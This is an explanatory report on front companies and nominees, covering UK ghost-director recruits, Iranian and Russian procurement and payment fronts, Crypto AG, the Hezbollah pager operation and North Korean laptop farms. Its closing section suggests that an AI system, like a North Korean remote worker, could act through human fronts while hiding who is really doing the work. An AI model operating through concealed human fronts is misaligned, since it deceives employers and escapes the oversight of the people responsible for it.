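A woman the BBC called Emma joined when her partner had left her with a six-month-old baby, a part-time job and all the bills. She received £150 for fronting six companies, and did this four times. That works out at £25 per company, against an allowance worth up to £4,000. Her only task was to upload letters from HMRC and Companies House to an online portal. She resigned after a short time, and a director in the Philippines replaced her the same day.

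"Donna", whose real name Tax Policy Associates withheld, helped to spread the offer. She announced on Facebook that "the free £1,600 is back" and promised £450 a time, up to four times (£1,800 in total). Dozens of people responded. One of them, "Kelly", asked for information on 15 March, and from late April she became a director of at least four companies. By mid-October she had resigned from all four, and directors in the Philippines had replaced her.

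Tax Policy Associates credits Donna herself with 23 appointments, but the software that searched the register rated only nine as certain. It rated the other 14 as possible matches, with confidence between 67% and 93%. A few of the 23 were posts as company secretary or partnership member. Donna took up the nine certain appointments between January and March 2017 and had left them all by 25 April.

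The filings of one of these companies show how little anybody cared who was in charge. Donna resigned in April 2017, but the company didn't tell the registry about her successor, a woman in the Philippines called Josefina, until August. For more than three months, anyone who looked up the company would have found no current director. When the company did report Josefina, it gave her starting date as 24 March, a month before Donna left. The company was struck off two years after it was formed.

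Directors in the Philippines cost less and were harder for HMRC to pursue. The BBC found that more than 40,000 people there had signed up, many from the poorest regions. To sign up, they needed a phone number, an email address, an internet connection and an identity document. One man, who had a wife and baby to support, said the work was very easy and the money was a big help. He could not remember his company's name, but recognised it from the portal when the BBC told him.

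The recruits knew that somebody was paying them to appear as directors, but Tax Policy Associates is sure they did not know the companies existed to commit tax fraud. Recruiting them did not require a story as elaborate as the one about oil equipment. The offer looked like the internet promotions Donna often shared, and the letters they uploaded made the job feel like routine office work.

### Why keep a nominee in the dark?

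The most obvious reason for telling nominees little is that they cannot reveal what they do not know. Woods expected prosecutors to offer nominees plea bargains in return for their clients' names, but Zhang did not know the client's name and so could not have made such a deal. A nominee who is paid $20 to direct a company may also ask for more money or call the police on learning that it is chartering a plane to carry $18 million worth of missiles. And a nominee who does not know that a company has money in the bank is unlikely to try to steal it.

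A cover story also makes recruitment easier. Many people will upload letters for £150, but presumably far fewer would do it if the advertisement mentioned tax fraud. A recruit who believes the story can also repeat it to a bank or an official without lying.

But a nominee who knows nothing is of little use beyond signing. If a bank clerk had phoned to ask what his company did, the director in the Philippines could not have answered. The principal can coach a nominee for such questions, but the nominee could later repeat anything they learn. An uninformed nominee may also follow a bad instruction without noticing the problem. Someone who understood why the form asked for a home address might have seen that writing "level 5" was a bad idea. Zhang followed her instructions 74 times, which created 74 identical offences and a visible link between the companies.

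Such people also have little reason to stay quiet. Zhang, Emma and the driver all talked to journalists. None of them could identify the principal, but they described how the recruiters worked. Emma and her counterparts in the Philippines between them led the BBC to two companies that ran the portals.

Principals get round much of this by taking the nominee out of the business. Port-Louis did not need to be reliable after she had signed the power of attorney. But the principal, or someone the principal does trust, then has to do the real work, which leaves emails, bank logins and security camera footage of office visits. The organisers of the Bangkok flight seem to have solved this by having a cut-out at every stage. The Kyiv brokers, for example, dealt with a company that claimed to be serving its client's client. This has kept the organisers from being publicly identified, but they still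 lost the cargo, because people who each know only a small part of a scheme cannot easily warn each other that something has gone wrong.

### How the law treats ignorance

A front who pleads ignorance has a good defence to some accusations but almost admits to others. Zhang could not be guilty of arms trafficking because she did not know about the arms, but she was guilty of making false statements because she knew that she did not live on the fifth floor of an office building. Justice Asher accepted that she was "blindly obeying instructions" and that what she did was nowhere near criminal fraud. But he held that an employee can always refuse, and that it should have been obvious to her that she was not giving the information the form required.

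The Facebook recruits made a more important false statement when they set up the companies, by declaring themselves to be the person with significant control. Tax Policy Associates points out that this was untrue, since they were following somebody else's instructions, and a crime if they did it intentionally or recklessly. UK law is stricter for filings made since March 2024. It is now an offence to deliver a materially false document to the registry without a reasonable excuse, and a more serious offence to do so knowingly. A recruit can therefore be convicted without proof of what she knew, although a court might still decide that being deceived was a reasonable excuse.

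Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, criminal courts can also treat someone as knowing a fact if that person suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Carelessness is not enough, so the doctrine does not cover Zhang, and probably does not cover the driver, who could not read what he signed. It may not cover a nominee with 577 companies either. She must have suspected that a few of her clients were crooks, but the doctrine requires her to have suspected that a particular company was laundering money, and someone who spends only a few minutes on each company may never suspect any one of them.

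Directors' duties work almost the other way round. A UK director must use the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of someone in that position. A director who never asked what the company did has not met that standard, so her ignorance is evidence against her. The company, or more likely its liquidator, can sue her for the resulting losses, though few liquidators would bother to sue a single mother who earned £600.

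Breach of these duties is mostly a civil matter. New Zealand has a criminal offence of serious breach, but it requires bad faith, which is hard to prove against someone who did not know what was going on. New Zealand Insolvency and Trustee Service's *Fraudulent roofing contractor Sam Oliver Spence imprisoned* reports the first prosecution, which ended in 2020 with a sentence of five and a half years. Spence was a contractor who had defrauded people, not a nominee.

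Disqualification depends least on what the director knew. Philip Croshaw and Suzanne Harley-Davies were both banned for what they had failed to do. A ban works against a professional nominee, who loses the business. It has little effect on a woman who never wanted to be a director, and even less on a man in the Philippines who could not name his company.

Nominees can also be held responsible under laws they have never heard of. On paper, Zhang was the manager of a consultancy in Bucharest, although she had never been to Romania. Romanian law makes a company's administrator legally responsible for it.

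### Should the authorities prosecute the recruits?

Tax Policy Associates wants people like Donna to be prosecuted, and the prosecutions widely publicised, "harsh as it may sound". It thinks people will stop lending their names only when they know the consequences are serious. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a charity-run group of tax advisers, warned the public about the schemes in 2023, but Tax Policy Associates doubts the warning reached many of the people who were tempted. It also proposes that new directors should have to type out a statement that they understand the penalties for fronting a company, because everybody ignores tick-boxes.

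Woods made a related argument about professionals. If a nominee can carry out a hidden owner's instructions without being liable, the owner has paid for an arrangement in which nobody is liable.

One reader of Tax Policy Associates' article said that someone they knew, who had a learning disability, was apparently being exploited in this way. The reader wanted safeguarding and advice on how to get a person out of a directorship. Long's *Uncovering The Growing Threat of Ghost Directors and Criminal Exploitation* similarly describes recruits as often vulnerable people who carry legal risks they may not understand, while the real owners stay protected. Long writes for Quantexa, which sells software for finding such networks, and gives no figures for how many recruits are vulnerable, but Emma's and the driver's accounts both fit the description.

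The two sides disagree about who the typical recruit is, and nobody seems to have counted. They also disagree about whether prosecution would reduce the number of fronts. Tax Policy Associates acknowledges that fraudsters could recruit abroad, where fewer people would hear about a British trial. It expects this to appeal to them less, because foreign directors make a supposedly British company look suspicious. The mini umbrella organisers got around this by using a British director at the start and a Filipino one afterwards.

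Prosecuting everyone also makes recruits less likely to come forward, and they are often the only witnesses who have dealt with the recruiter. Zhang's prosecution did not help the authorities find the people who sent the plane. It may have made other office managers in Auckland more careful about what they signed, but there is no evidence either way.

Recruits who do more than sign are better targets. Donna advertised the scheme to her friends, which Emma did not say she had done, and someone who takes part a fourth time has had more time to wonder why a stranger keeps paying to use her name. For a first-time recruit who had no money and was told a plausible story, a warning and a quick way to remove her name from the register would probably achieve more, provided that she tells investigators who hired her. Neither approach would help the driver, who needed a way to find out that he was a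 director.

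## How do Russian and Iranian military buyers use front companies and straw buyers?

Russia and Iran build many of their own weapons, but they need foreign engines and electronics, and Western export controls bar manufacturers from selling them these parts. So they buy through front companies and straw buyers. A straw buyer orders goods as if for itself, then passes them on to someone the supplier could not lawfully sell to.

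### What the front has to hide

Many of the parts are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. An engine that suits a small survey aircraft may also suit an attack drone. Before shipping controlled goods, an exporter has to consider who will finally receive them (the end user) and what the recipient will do with them (the end use), and may need a government licence. The exporter's bank separately looks at who is paying.

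The front therefore has to hide the end user, the end use and the source of payment, and its answers have to be consistent. For example, an exporter or a bank could notice if a company that says it surveys farmland orders 500 engines, wants them delivered to a freight warehouse or pays through a furniture trader.

A procurement front only has to last until the goods arrive, after which the principal can discard it. Someone who hides wealth by putting a villa in a cousin's name needs the arrangement to last for decades, and has to worry that the cousin will sell it. But a procurement front has to satisfy a supplier who knows the product, the goods have to cross borders with paperwork, and a part found in a crashed drone may carry a serial number that leads back to the sale.

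Ownership registers also help less. A trader in Hong Kong may own all the shares in his company, run it himself and buy engines for Iran on commission. A register that names him as the beneficial owner is correct, because he is nobody's nominee, but he lies about who his customer is. *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (FATF, 2025), a report on how states pay for weapons of mass destruction and get round sanctions, similarly treats the use of intermediaries and the hiding of beneficial ownership as separate methods, alongside cryptocurrency and the abuse of shipping.

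### Engines for the Shahed drone

In February 2024 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed sanctions on a network that supplied Iran's drone programme. FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) summarises the case. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity.) Two Hong Kong companies, FY International Trading and Duling Technology HK, were fronts for an Iranian procurement company called Pishtazan Kavosh Gostar Boshra. They made transactions worth millions of dollars to buy turbine engines and other components of US and Western origin.

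The parts were for the Shahed-136, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, which the Russian military was to use in Ukraine. A supplier would have seen a Hong Kong trading company. Even if it had traced the order to the Iranian buyer, it would still not have identified the Russian military as the end user.

FinCEN doesn't say how many engines were involved, what the two companies told their suppliers, or which record exposed them. Its description of the goods is also a little odd, since the Shahed-136 has a propeller and most accounts give it a piston engine. A sanctions listing is an administrative decision that OFAC can make without a trial. The case is good evidence of what the US government believes about the route, but only a court record would show how the fronts got past the suppliers.

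FinCEN found in bank records that about $413 million went in 2024 to companies it thought might be buying controlled technology for Iran. Companies in Oman received 44% of this, those in Hong Kong 25% and those in mainland China 13%. They spent almost all their money at electronics and technology firms, as a genuine distributor would, so a bank that examined only their outgoing payments could easily miss the problem. But 87% of the money they received came from likely shell companies, whereas a genuine distributor is paid by customers who use electronics.

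In one example, a likely shell company in Hong Kong sent about $60 million to eight possible procurement companies in Oman and Qatar between January and May 2024. In another, an Omani company received about $30 million from two Hong Kong shell companies in three months.

### How Iran turns oil into dollars

Most of the money comes from oil, which Iran sells mainly to small independent refineries in China known as "teapots". Baker McKenzie's *FinCEN Issues Alert on IRGC Money Laundering Through Front Companies*, a law firm's summary of another FinCEN warning, describes sellers hiding the oil's origin by blending it with oil from elsewhere and forging papers that call it "Malaysian blend".

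The refineries pay front companies. According to OFAC, one refinery, Shandong Shengxing Chemical, sent more than $800 million to an Iranian front called China Oil and Petroleum Company between March 2020 and January 2023. The money then moves from fronts like this to shell companies. A typical shell is registered in Hong Kong, has a mainland Chinese bank account of a type offered to foreign companies, and sends dollars to another shell in Dubai.

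Exchange houses in Iran, which are licensed to change and send money, direct many of these shells. OFAC says Mansour and Nasser Zarringhalam used their exchange houses to oversee fronts such as Magical Eagle Ltd. and Golden Pen General Trading. A sanctioned Iranian seller can deal with the exchange house at home while a front abroad receives the dollars, so the seller's name does not appear on the transfer.

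Using dollars also exposes these payments to American banks. To send dollars, a bank in Dubai or Shanghai usually needs an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account. The American bank can therefore see a payment between two foreign companies that aren't its customers, and must report it if it looks suspicious. In such reports for 2024, FinCEN identified about $9 billion of potential Iranian shadow banking, its term for this system of fronts, banks and exchange houses.

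| Type of company | Sent or received | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | $5 billion | 56% |
| Oil companies linked to Iran | $4 billion | 44% |
| Shipping companies | $707 million | 8% |
| Investment companies | $665 million | 7% |
| Possible procurement companies | $413 million | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one payment can involve two types of company. Almost all the money (96%) involved a company in Hong Kong, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

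FinCEN called a company a likely shell if it showed several signs, such as recent formation, little or no internet presence, and large payments with no clear purpose. Many also had similar names to companies that OFAC had already listed, or shared an address or trading partners with them. One Dubai company received more than $400 million in six months from three likely shells in Hong Kong. Because these signs also fit other crimes, FinCEN checked each link to Iran separately and removed transactions whose link it could not confirm.

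This search method works best on companies that resemble or deal with ones already caught, so it could miss a front with a new address and new trading partners. FinCEN also counted only transactions of at least $500,000. The 2,027 transactions it counted averaged about $4.4 million, which is normal for an oil payment but large for a microchip order. The $413 million for procurement may therefore leave out many of the smaller purchases that matter most to a drone factory.

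Other features of the data push the total up. Banks report attempted payments as well as completed ones, and some of the payments they report are lawful. The same dollars can also be counted more than once as they move from a refinery's supplier to a Hong Kong shell company and then to Dubai. So $9 billion is an estimate of suspicious payments through American banks. Iran's actual income could be much lower, or higher if much of the trade avoids dollars.

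### Iranian fronts in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump began a "maximum pressure" campaign against Iran. FinCEN counted about $14.7 billion of potentially Iranian activity between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026). That is about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024, so the campaign seems to have made little difference to the traffic that banks detect. It may still have reduced the actual traffic, because FinCEN issued several warnings in the period and banks may have become better at spotting Iranian fronts.

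FinCEN found that the methods had stayed much the same. The largest route, from banks in mainland China to banks in the UAE, carried about $2.6 billion. Banks in Singapore and the UK each sent more than $900 million to the UAE. A newer concern was companies registered in the Marshall Islands and the British Virgin Islands, usually at addresses linked to corporate registries.

On the day FinCEN published these figures, the Treasury sanctioned two dozen exchange houses and front companies, including firms in the UAE, Turkey and Hong Kong. According to the Treasury, Iran's central bank oversees the whole system (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*).

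Sanctions on individual fronts can do damage if there are few of them, and FinCEN attributed 95% of the 2024 activity to 166 companies. But shell companies are cheap to replace. Banks willing to open accounts for them are much harder to find, which may explain why officials have also targeted banks. In August 2026, the US Treasury took action against Banque Misr UAE. It estimated that the bank had processed about $1.8 billion since January 2024 for 103 companies that may belong to Iranian networks, an average of more than $17 million each.

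### How A7 pays Russia's suppliers

Russian buyers also have trouble paying foreign suppliers, because a transfer from a sanctioned Russian bank would alarm the supplier even if the order looked harmless. A company called A7 offers to solve this problem. Ilan Shor, a Russian-Moldovan businessman convicted of fraud, set it up in 2024 with Promsvyazbank, a state-backed Russian bank that serves the arms industry. In August 2026 the UK's National Crime Agency issued an alert warning banks and other businesses about A7, the first such alert for the whole industry according to the UK government's *UK leads way in disrupting shadowy Russian sanctions evasion network*.

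The National Crime Agency's *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026) describes how A7 pays foreign suppliers for customers in Russia. The customer buys a promissory note from A7 and uses it as credit for a payment abroad. A7 already holds money outside Russia, in accounts belonging to shell companies that it calls "sub-agents". One of these companies pays the supplier, and A7 issues a false invoice to explain the payment. No bank transfer leaves Russia, and to the supplier's bank the payment looks like an ordinary one from a company in a third country.

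People inside Russia run the sub-agents. A7 builds a website and email addresses for each company, and its staff write to the bank as if they worked for that company. They use virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to appear to be in the same country as the bank. Much of what makes an A7 company look local is software, whereas the nominees on Sark at least had to receive a courier and sign the papers. Somebody must still have opened the bank account, and the agency does not explain who the registered directors are or what they know.

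A7 claimed to have settled more than $86 billion in its first year. By January 2026 it claimed 7.5 trillion roubles, or $91.5 billion, which would be about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. FinCEN traced only $17 billion through the sub-agents between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what A7 claims, over a slightly different period. A7 has reason to exaggerate because it is advertising to customers, but FinCEN cannot have identified every sub-agent, so the true figure is probably between the two.

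A7 also claims to handle more than 2,000 transactions a day. If the $91.5 billion covers roughly a year, the average payment would be about $125,000, which is below the minimum FinCEN used in its Iranian analysis.

It is unclear how much of A7's business pays for weapons parts. The National Crime Agency quotes a finding that A7's clients include some of the most important companies in Russia's military industry, and it warns that A7 may be helping to finance weapons proliferation. Kyiv Independent's *UK targets crypto networks and shell companies helping Russia dodge sanctions* reports that Ukraine's government goes further, describing A7 as enabling payments for components of Russian missiles. The British alert does not match any payment to a particular component, and it takes most of its detail from two investigations by outside researchers, the Open-Source Centre and the Centre for Information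 Resilience. If A7 handled anything close to 13% of Russia's trade, it would also have to be paying for many ordinary imports. A bank that discovers an A7 shell company has therefore found a hidden Russian customer, but it still needs to find out what goods the payments were for.

The National Crime Agency advises banks to look for invoices that list goods the supplier does not normally sell, because A7 writes a false description of the goods but the supplier's real business stays the same. It also lists two other warning signs: young companies that make large payments to established firms in unrelated industries, and customers who log in from the right country but from a location that does not match their address. The agency says none of these signs is enough by itself.

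A7 has changed its routes at least once. It first relied heavily on companies in Kyrgyzstan, and by one estimate around $8 billion had passed through a single Kyrgyz trading company by April 2025. That company went into liquidation in February 2026, but A7 had moved most of its business elsewhere by August 2025, when 78% of its transactions went through Chinese jurisdictions. A7 has since opened offices in Nigeria and Zimbabwe.

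The United States sanctioned several A7 companies in August 2025. Ukraine followed in February 2026, and the UK announced new sanctions against the network in May. On 1 October 2026, OFAC declared the whole network a significant transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed a rule to ban fund transfers involving its sub-agents. The Treasury says that Iran's central bank and its Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the Iranian armed forces, use the same sub-agents. If so, a bank that detects a sub-agent cannot assume that the hidden customer is Russian.

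### What the 16% figure measures

Much of this traffic passes through countries that are slow to act against it. FATF found that only 16% of the countries it and its regional partners had assessed were highly or substantially effective at applying financial sanctions against weapons proliferation. The figure covers only sanctions that the UN Security Council has imposed over weapons of mass destruction, though it is often used as shorthand for weak sanctions enforcement in general. When FATF published it in June 2025, those were chiefly sanctions on North Korea, which FATF considers the most significant actor. The UN restored its sanctions on Iran that September, but it has none on Russia, which can veto them.

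A country could therefore do well on this measure and still let A7's companies open bank accounts, because no UN resolution requires it to stop them. The US and its allies can threaten to cut the country's banks off from dollars or pounds, but the country may not be breaking any rule it has accepted. The lack of such a rule seems a bigger obstacle to stopping Russian procurement than the poor scores.

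### Where the US rule on affiliates stands

The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Traditionally, a listing did not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, so a listed firm could buy through a subsidiary with a different name, and an exporter who searched the list for that name would find nothing.

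On 30 September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security briefly closed this gap. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the new rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together owned at least 50%. If one listed firm owned 30% of a distributor and another owned 25%, the rule covered the distributor because their combined stake was 55%. The bureau modelled this on the Treasury's older 50 percent rule for sanctions.

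The rule lasted about six weeks. The White House suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade arrangement with China, but the suspension applied to every country, so it also helped subsidiaries of listed Russian and Iranian firms. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* noted that the rule would return automatically after a year unless the government extended the suspension. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, an exporter therefore does not have to refuse a customer merely because listed firms own most of it, but the exporter still may not supply a listed firm through that customer.

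If the rule returns, exporters will have to find out who owns their foreign customers, which is difficult in many of the places where procurement fronts register. A listed firm could also hold its shares in a customer under a friend's name, and the exporter would then calculate the listed firm's stake as zero. The rule would be most useful against large companies that own their subsidiaries openly. It would not cover the Hong Kong trader who really owns his company and buys engines for Iran on commission.

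## How have intelligence services and North Korean remote workers used local fronts?

A company that buys drone engines for Iran can close once the goods arrive. The CIA secretly owned a front company that traded for decades, and an Israeli operation appears to have needed one for about two years. North Korea's remote workers often use a person with an American address instead of a company. The records of these cases are uneven, but they show at least partly who acted as fronts, what those people knew, what they supplied and how their link to the hidden party was exposed.

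### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss firm founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold machines for encrypting messages. In Munich in 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement about the firm, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). They bought into it in 1971 behind a foundation registered in Liechtenstein, as Swissinfo's *Former Swiss defence minister denies knowledge of Crypto-CIA links* reports. The agencies then rigged the machines so that they could easily break the codes. The firm's customers included more than 120 countries, among them Iran, India and Pakistan, according to The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald.

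The agencies hid behind a legal structure and behind the company itself. A Liechtenstein law firm helped to conceal the owners, and The Washington Post reported that it used bearer shares so that no registration document had to name them. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, adds that a trustee firm linked to the accountants KPMG played a part. Crypto AG also served as a front because it was a real manufacturer in neutral Switzerland, with engineers and a sales force, and sold its customers real machines.

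Hardly anybody at the firm knew who owned it. According to the CIA's internal history, as The Washington Post reported it, Sture Nyberg, who ran the company from day to day, was the only member of the new board who knew of the agency's involvement. The agencies later told a few more managers. Swissinfo reports that it is unclear who knew what and when. It also reports that the CIA papers mention a Swiss politician who sat on the board from 1992 to 2016, though this does not prove that anyone told him. Some people outside the firm may have known more than most of its directors. Swissinfo's *Ex-cabinet members had knowledge of Crypto business dealings, say papers* reports that archived documents name at least two former Swiss ministers who knew of the firm's dealings.

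The salesmen could sincerely vouch for the machines, but some engineers were skilled enough to notice weaknesses in the designs, and managers had to deflect their concerns. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for about nine months. He knew no secret to reveal, but after returning home he took his questions to the press.

Suspicion therefore came decades before proof. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, commented that the rigging wasn't really news, but the classified documents detailing it were. Reporters had obtained the CIA's history of the operation and published its contents in February 2020, two years after the firm's liquidation. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found later that year that Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since 1993. No bank, auditor or company registry is publicly known to have identified the owners,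 and the link came out through the owners' own records.

### BAC Consulting and the exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same time. The explosions killed at least 12 people, including two children, and injured nearly 3,000. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Its founder said the next day that Gold Apollo had not made them and had licensed its brand to BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest.

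BAC's chief executive, Cristiana Bársony-Arcidiacono, confirmed to NBC News that her company had worked with Gold Apollo, but she denied making the pagers and said, "I am just the intermediate." Her mother told the Associated Press that her daughter had not been involved in the attack.

Officials have confirmed some facts about the pagers, but in the statements described here they did not say who controlled BAC. Hungary said that BAC was a trading intermediary with one registered manager and no factory in the country, and that the pagers had never been in Hungary. Reporters in Hungary had linked the sale to a company in Sofia owned by a Norwegian citizen, but Bulgaria's security agency said that no such pagers had passed through Bulgaria. Taiwanese prosecutors closed their inquiry in November 2024 without charging anyone. That month Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, acknowledged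 that he had approved the pager operation.

The claim that it was an Israeli front comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times attributed it to three intelligence officers briefed on the operation, who said Israel had also set up at least two other shell companies to hide who was making the pagers. In December 2024 two retired officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, appeared on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in masks and under false names. They described a chain of shell companies and said Gold Apollo had not known who it was dealing with.

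These accounts are consistent with each other, and after Netanyahu's admission it is hard to think who else would have wanted the licence. But people who are proud of an operation are not the most reliable witnesses to its details, and nothing they have said settles what Bársony-Arcidiacono knew. A director would say "I am just the intermediate" whether or not she believed she was brokering ordinary pagers.

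BAC supplied a plausible seller and the right to use a familiar brand, but it seems to have had little else. Reporters who visited its Budapest address found the company's name on a sheet of paper on a glass door. The cover lasted from BAC's registration in 2022 until the day after the explosions, when anyone could read the brand name on the wreckage and the cover was no longer needed.

### How a laptop farm works

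North Korea has thousands of trained programmers whom US companies cannot lawfully employ. Many live in China or Russia. They pose as Americans to apply for remote jobs, using stolen or borrowed names, and are often hired.

The employer then mails a laptop to the new worker's supposed home. An American at that address, called a facilitator, connects it to the internet and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the worker appears to be logging in from Arizona. A home with several of these laptops is known as a laptop farm.

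Christina Chapman ran one of the largest laptop farms for North Korean remote workers. In 2020 someone contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). Her lawyers' filings, quoted in The Guardian, describe low-paid jobs, unstable housing and a mother with cancer who needed her care. For three years she took in laptops at her home and labeled each with the employer's name and the matching stolen identity. At one point she had so much work that she hired two assistants, according to *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025).

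The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that she also forged payroll cheques, received the workers' wages in her own bank accounts and sent the money overseas. She shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The employers included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network.

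Other facilitators supplied different things:

- Minh Vong supplied himself. Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* recounts how he appeared on a video call with a chief executive in March 2023 and held up his own driving licence and US passport. He had no degree and had never worked as a developer. The company put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, and a man in China did the work.
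- Alexander Travis, a serving soldier, and two men in California lent their names and addresses. An earlier Justice Department announcement says that Travis and one of the others also took drug tests for the workers.
- Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who are not related, set up shell companies so that the workers seemed to belong to American businesses. Kejia Wang also managed at least five other facilitators, as Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* explains.
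- Erick Prince used his own company to supply "certified" IT workers, and Matthew Knoot hosted laptops in Nashville that employers had addressed to "Andrew M." Both cases are in Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.
- Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was a wholesaler. Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* says he managed as many as 871 identities through a website and paid Americans in three states to host computers. He received 60 months in prison.

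### What the facilitators earned

| Facilitators | Employers | Salaries or revenue | Facilitators' pay | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 in the US, 2 international | more than $17 million | $176,850 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang | more than 100 | more than $5 million | nearly $700,000 among six people | 108 and 92 months |
| Vong | at least 13 | more than $970,000 | not given | 15 months |
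| Prince | more than 64 | more than $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Knoot | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Travis, Salazar, Phagnasay | not given | about $1.28 million | $51,397, $4,500 and $3,450 | 12 months for Travis, probation for the others |

Chapman kept about 1% of the money, or less than $60,000 a year, and had assistants to pay. Knoot kept about 6% and Prince about 9%. The Wangs' group kept the most, up to 14%, but they also ran the companies that received the salaries.

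The spread within the last row is even wider. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* lists forfeiture orders of $193,265 for Travis, $409,876 for Jason Salazar and $681,926 for Audricus Phagnasay. These add up to almost exactly the total salaries in the case, so each man apparently has to forfeit everything that employers paid in his name. If so, Travis had kept about 27% of the salaries paid in his name and Phagnasay about 0.5%. Phagnasay must therefore forfeit nearly 200 times what he earned, which makes his punishment heavier than the three years of probation and $2,000 fine that CyberScoop reported would suggest.

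The salaries in the table total about $25 million over several years. *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a UN estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year worldwide. Even if that estimate is too high by half, these cases cover a small part of the trade, and facilitators who haven't been caught may be paid differently.

### What the facilitators knew

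Kejia Wang went to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme, and one of the people he met was a former classmate he knew was North Korean. Vong knew that his contact was in China. Travis and the two Californians admitted knowing that the workers were outside the United States. Chapman told the FBI she did not know that North Korea was involved, although she deleted about ten Skype conversations when agents raided her home.

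Chapman's claim may be true. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says that the workers look for Americans in financial difficulty and often pose as Chinese people who need a temporary US presence, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. But the claim was a weak defence. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, identity theft and money laundering conspiracy, and a person can commit all of these without knowing which country the money is going to. She did know that the people using her laptops were not the people whose names she had written on them.

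Some facilitators may also be victims. In 2024 Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX, and his colleagues set up their own front company and advertised jobs. They told one applicant to come in person to prove his identity, and expected never to hear from him again. Instead, a young man called David, who was not the man from the video interviews, arrived with a genuine government ID, signed the papers and passed the identity check. The laptop then went to Minnesota, where Barnhart says someone called Aaron accepted it in David's name.

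David told Gerut that someone had stolen his identity, and that he had found ten jobs in his name going back to when he was 19. Aaron denied knowing anything. If Barnhart is right about the visit, identity theft alone cannot explain it, though David could have been helping with one job while someone else used his name for the other nine. No court has examined either account. In early 2026 both names appeared on the board of an employment company for tech workers, which Barnhart's team considers another North Korean front, though by then the two men may have had nothing to do with it.

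### How investigators found the farms

According to Sullivan's *From homeless to helping North Korea’s weapons program*, Chapman's operation collapsed after one employer noticed a worker doing something suspicious and complained to the FBI. In October 2023, agents searched her house and seized more than 90 laptops. The notes she had used to keep the business organized showed them which employer and which stolen identity went with each laptop.

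The FBI says the North Koreans have since moved to more farms with fewer laptops in each, and the latest raids support this. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, searches at more than 40 suspected farms in Texas and the seizure of about 187 devices, an average of fewer than five per address. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that two Americans are accused of helping to place workers at about 70 companies. Neither has been convicted. A raid on a farm of five laptops exposes at most a handful of employers, so the police need many more raids to do as much damage as they did at Chapman's house.

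Employers still do not reliably spot the workers either. In 2025 the IRS described the workers' attempts to get jobs at two government agencies as generally unsuccessful, but in August 2026 *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reported that a federal agency had hired one of them.

### Why the North Korean case matters most for a principal that can never appear

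CIA and Mossad officers can travel, sign documents under false names and meet the people who work for them, so they stay hidden by choice. A North Korean programmer cannot turn up at an office in Virginia, and neither could an AI system, but the laptop farms show that little of a job depends on being there in person.

Employers of North Korean remote workers received real code and often paid for it for months. The code may be good, so reviewing it may not expose the workers, whereas a bank that looks closely at one of A7's shell companies should find false invoices. Only the workers' names and locations are false, so only checks on those can expose them.

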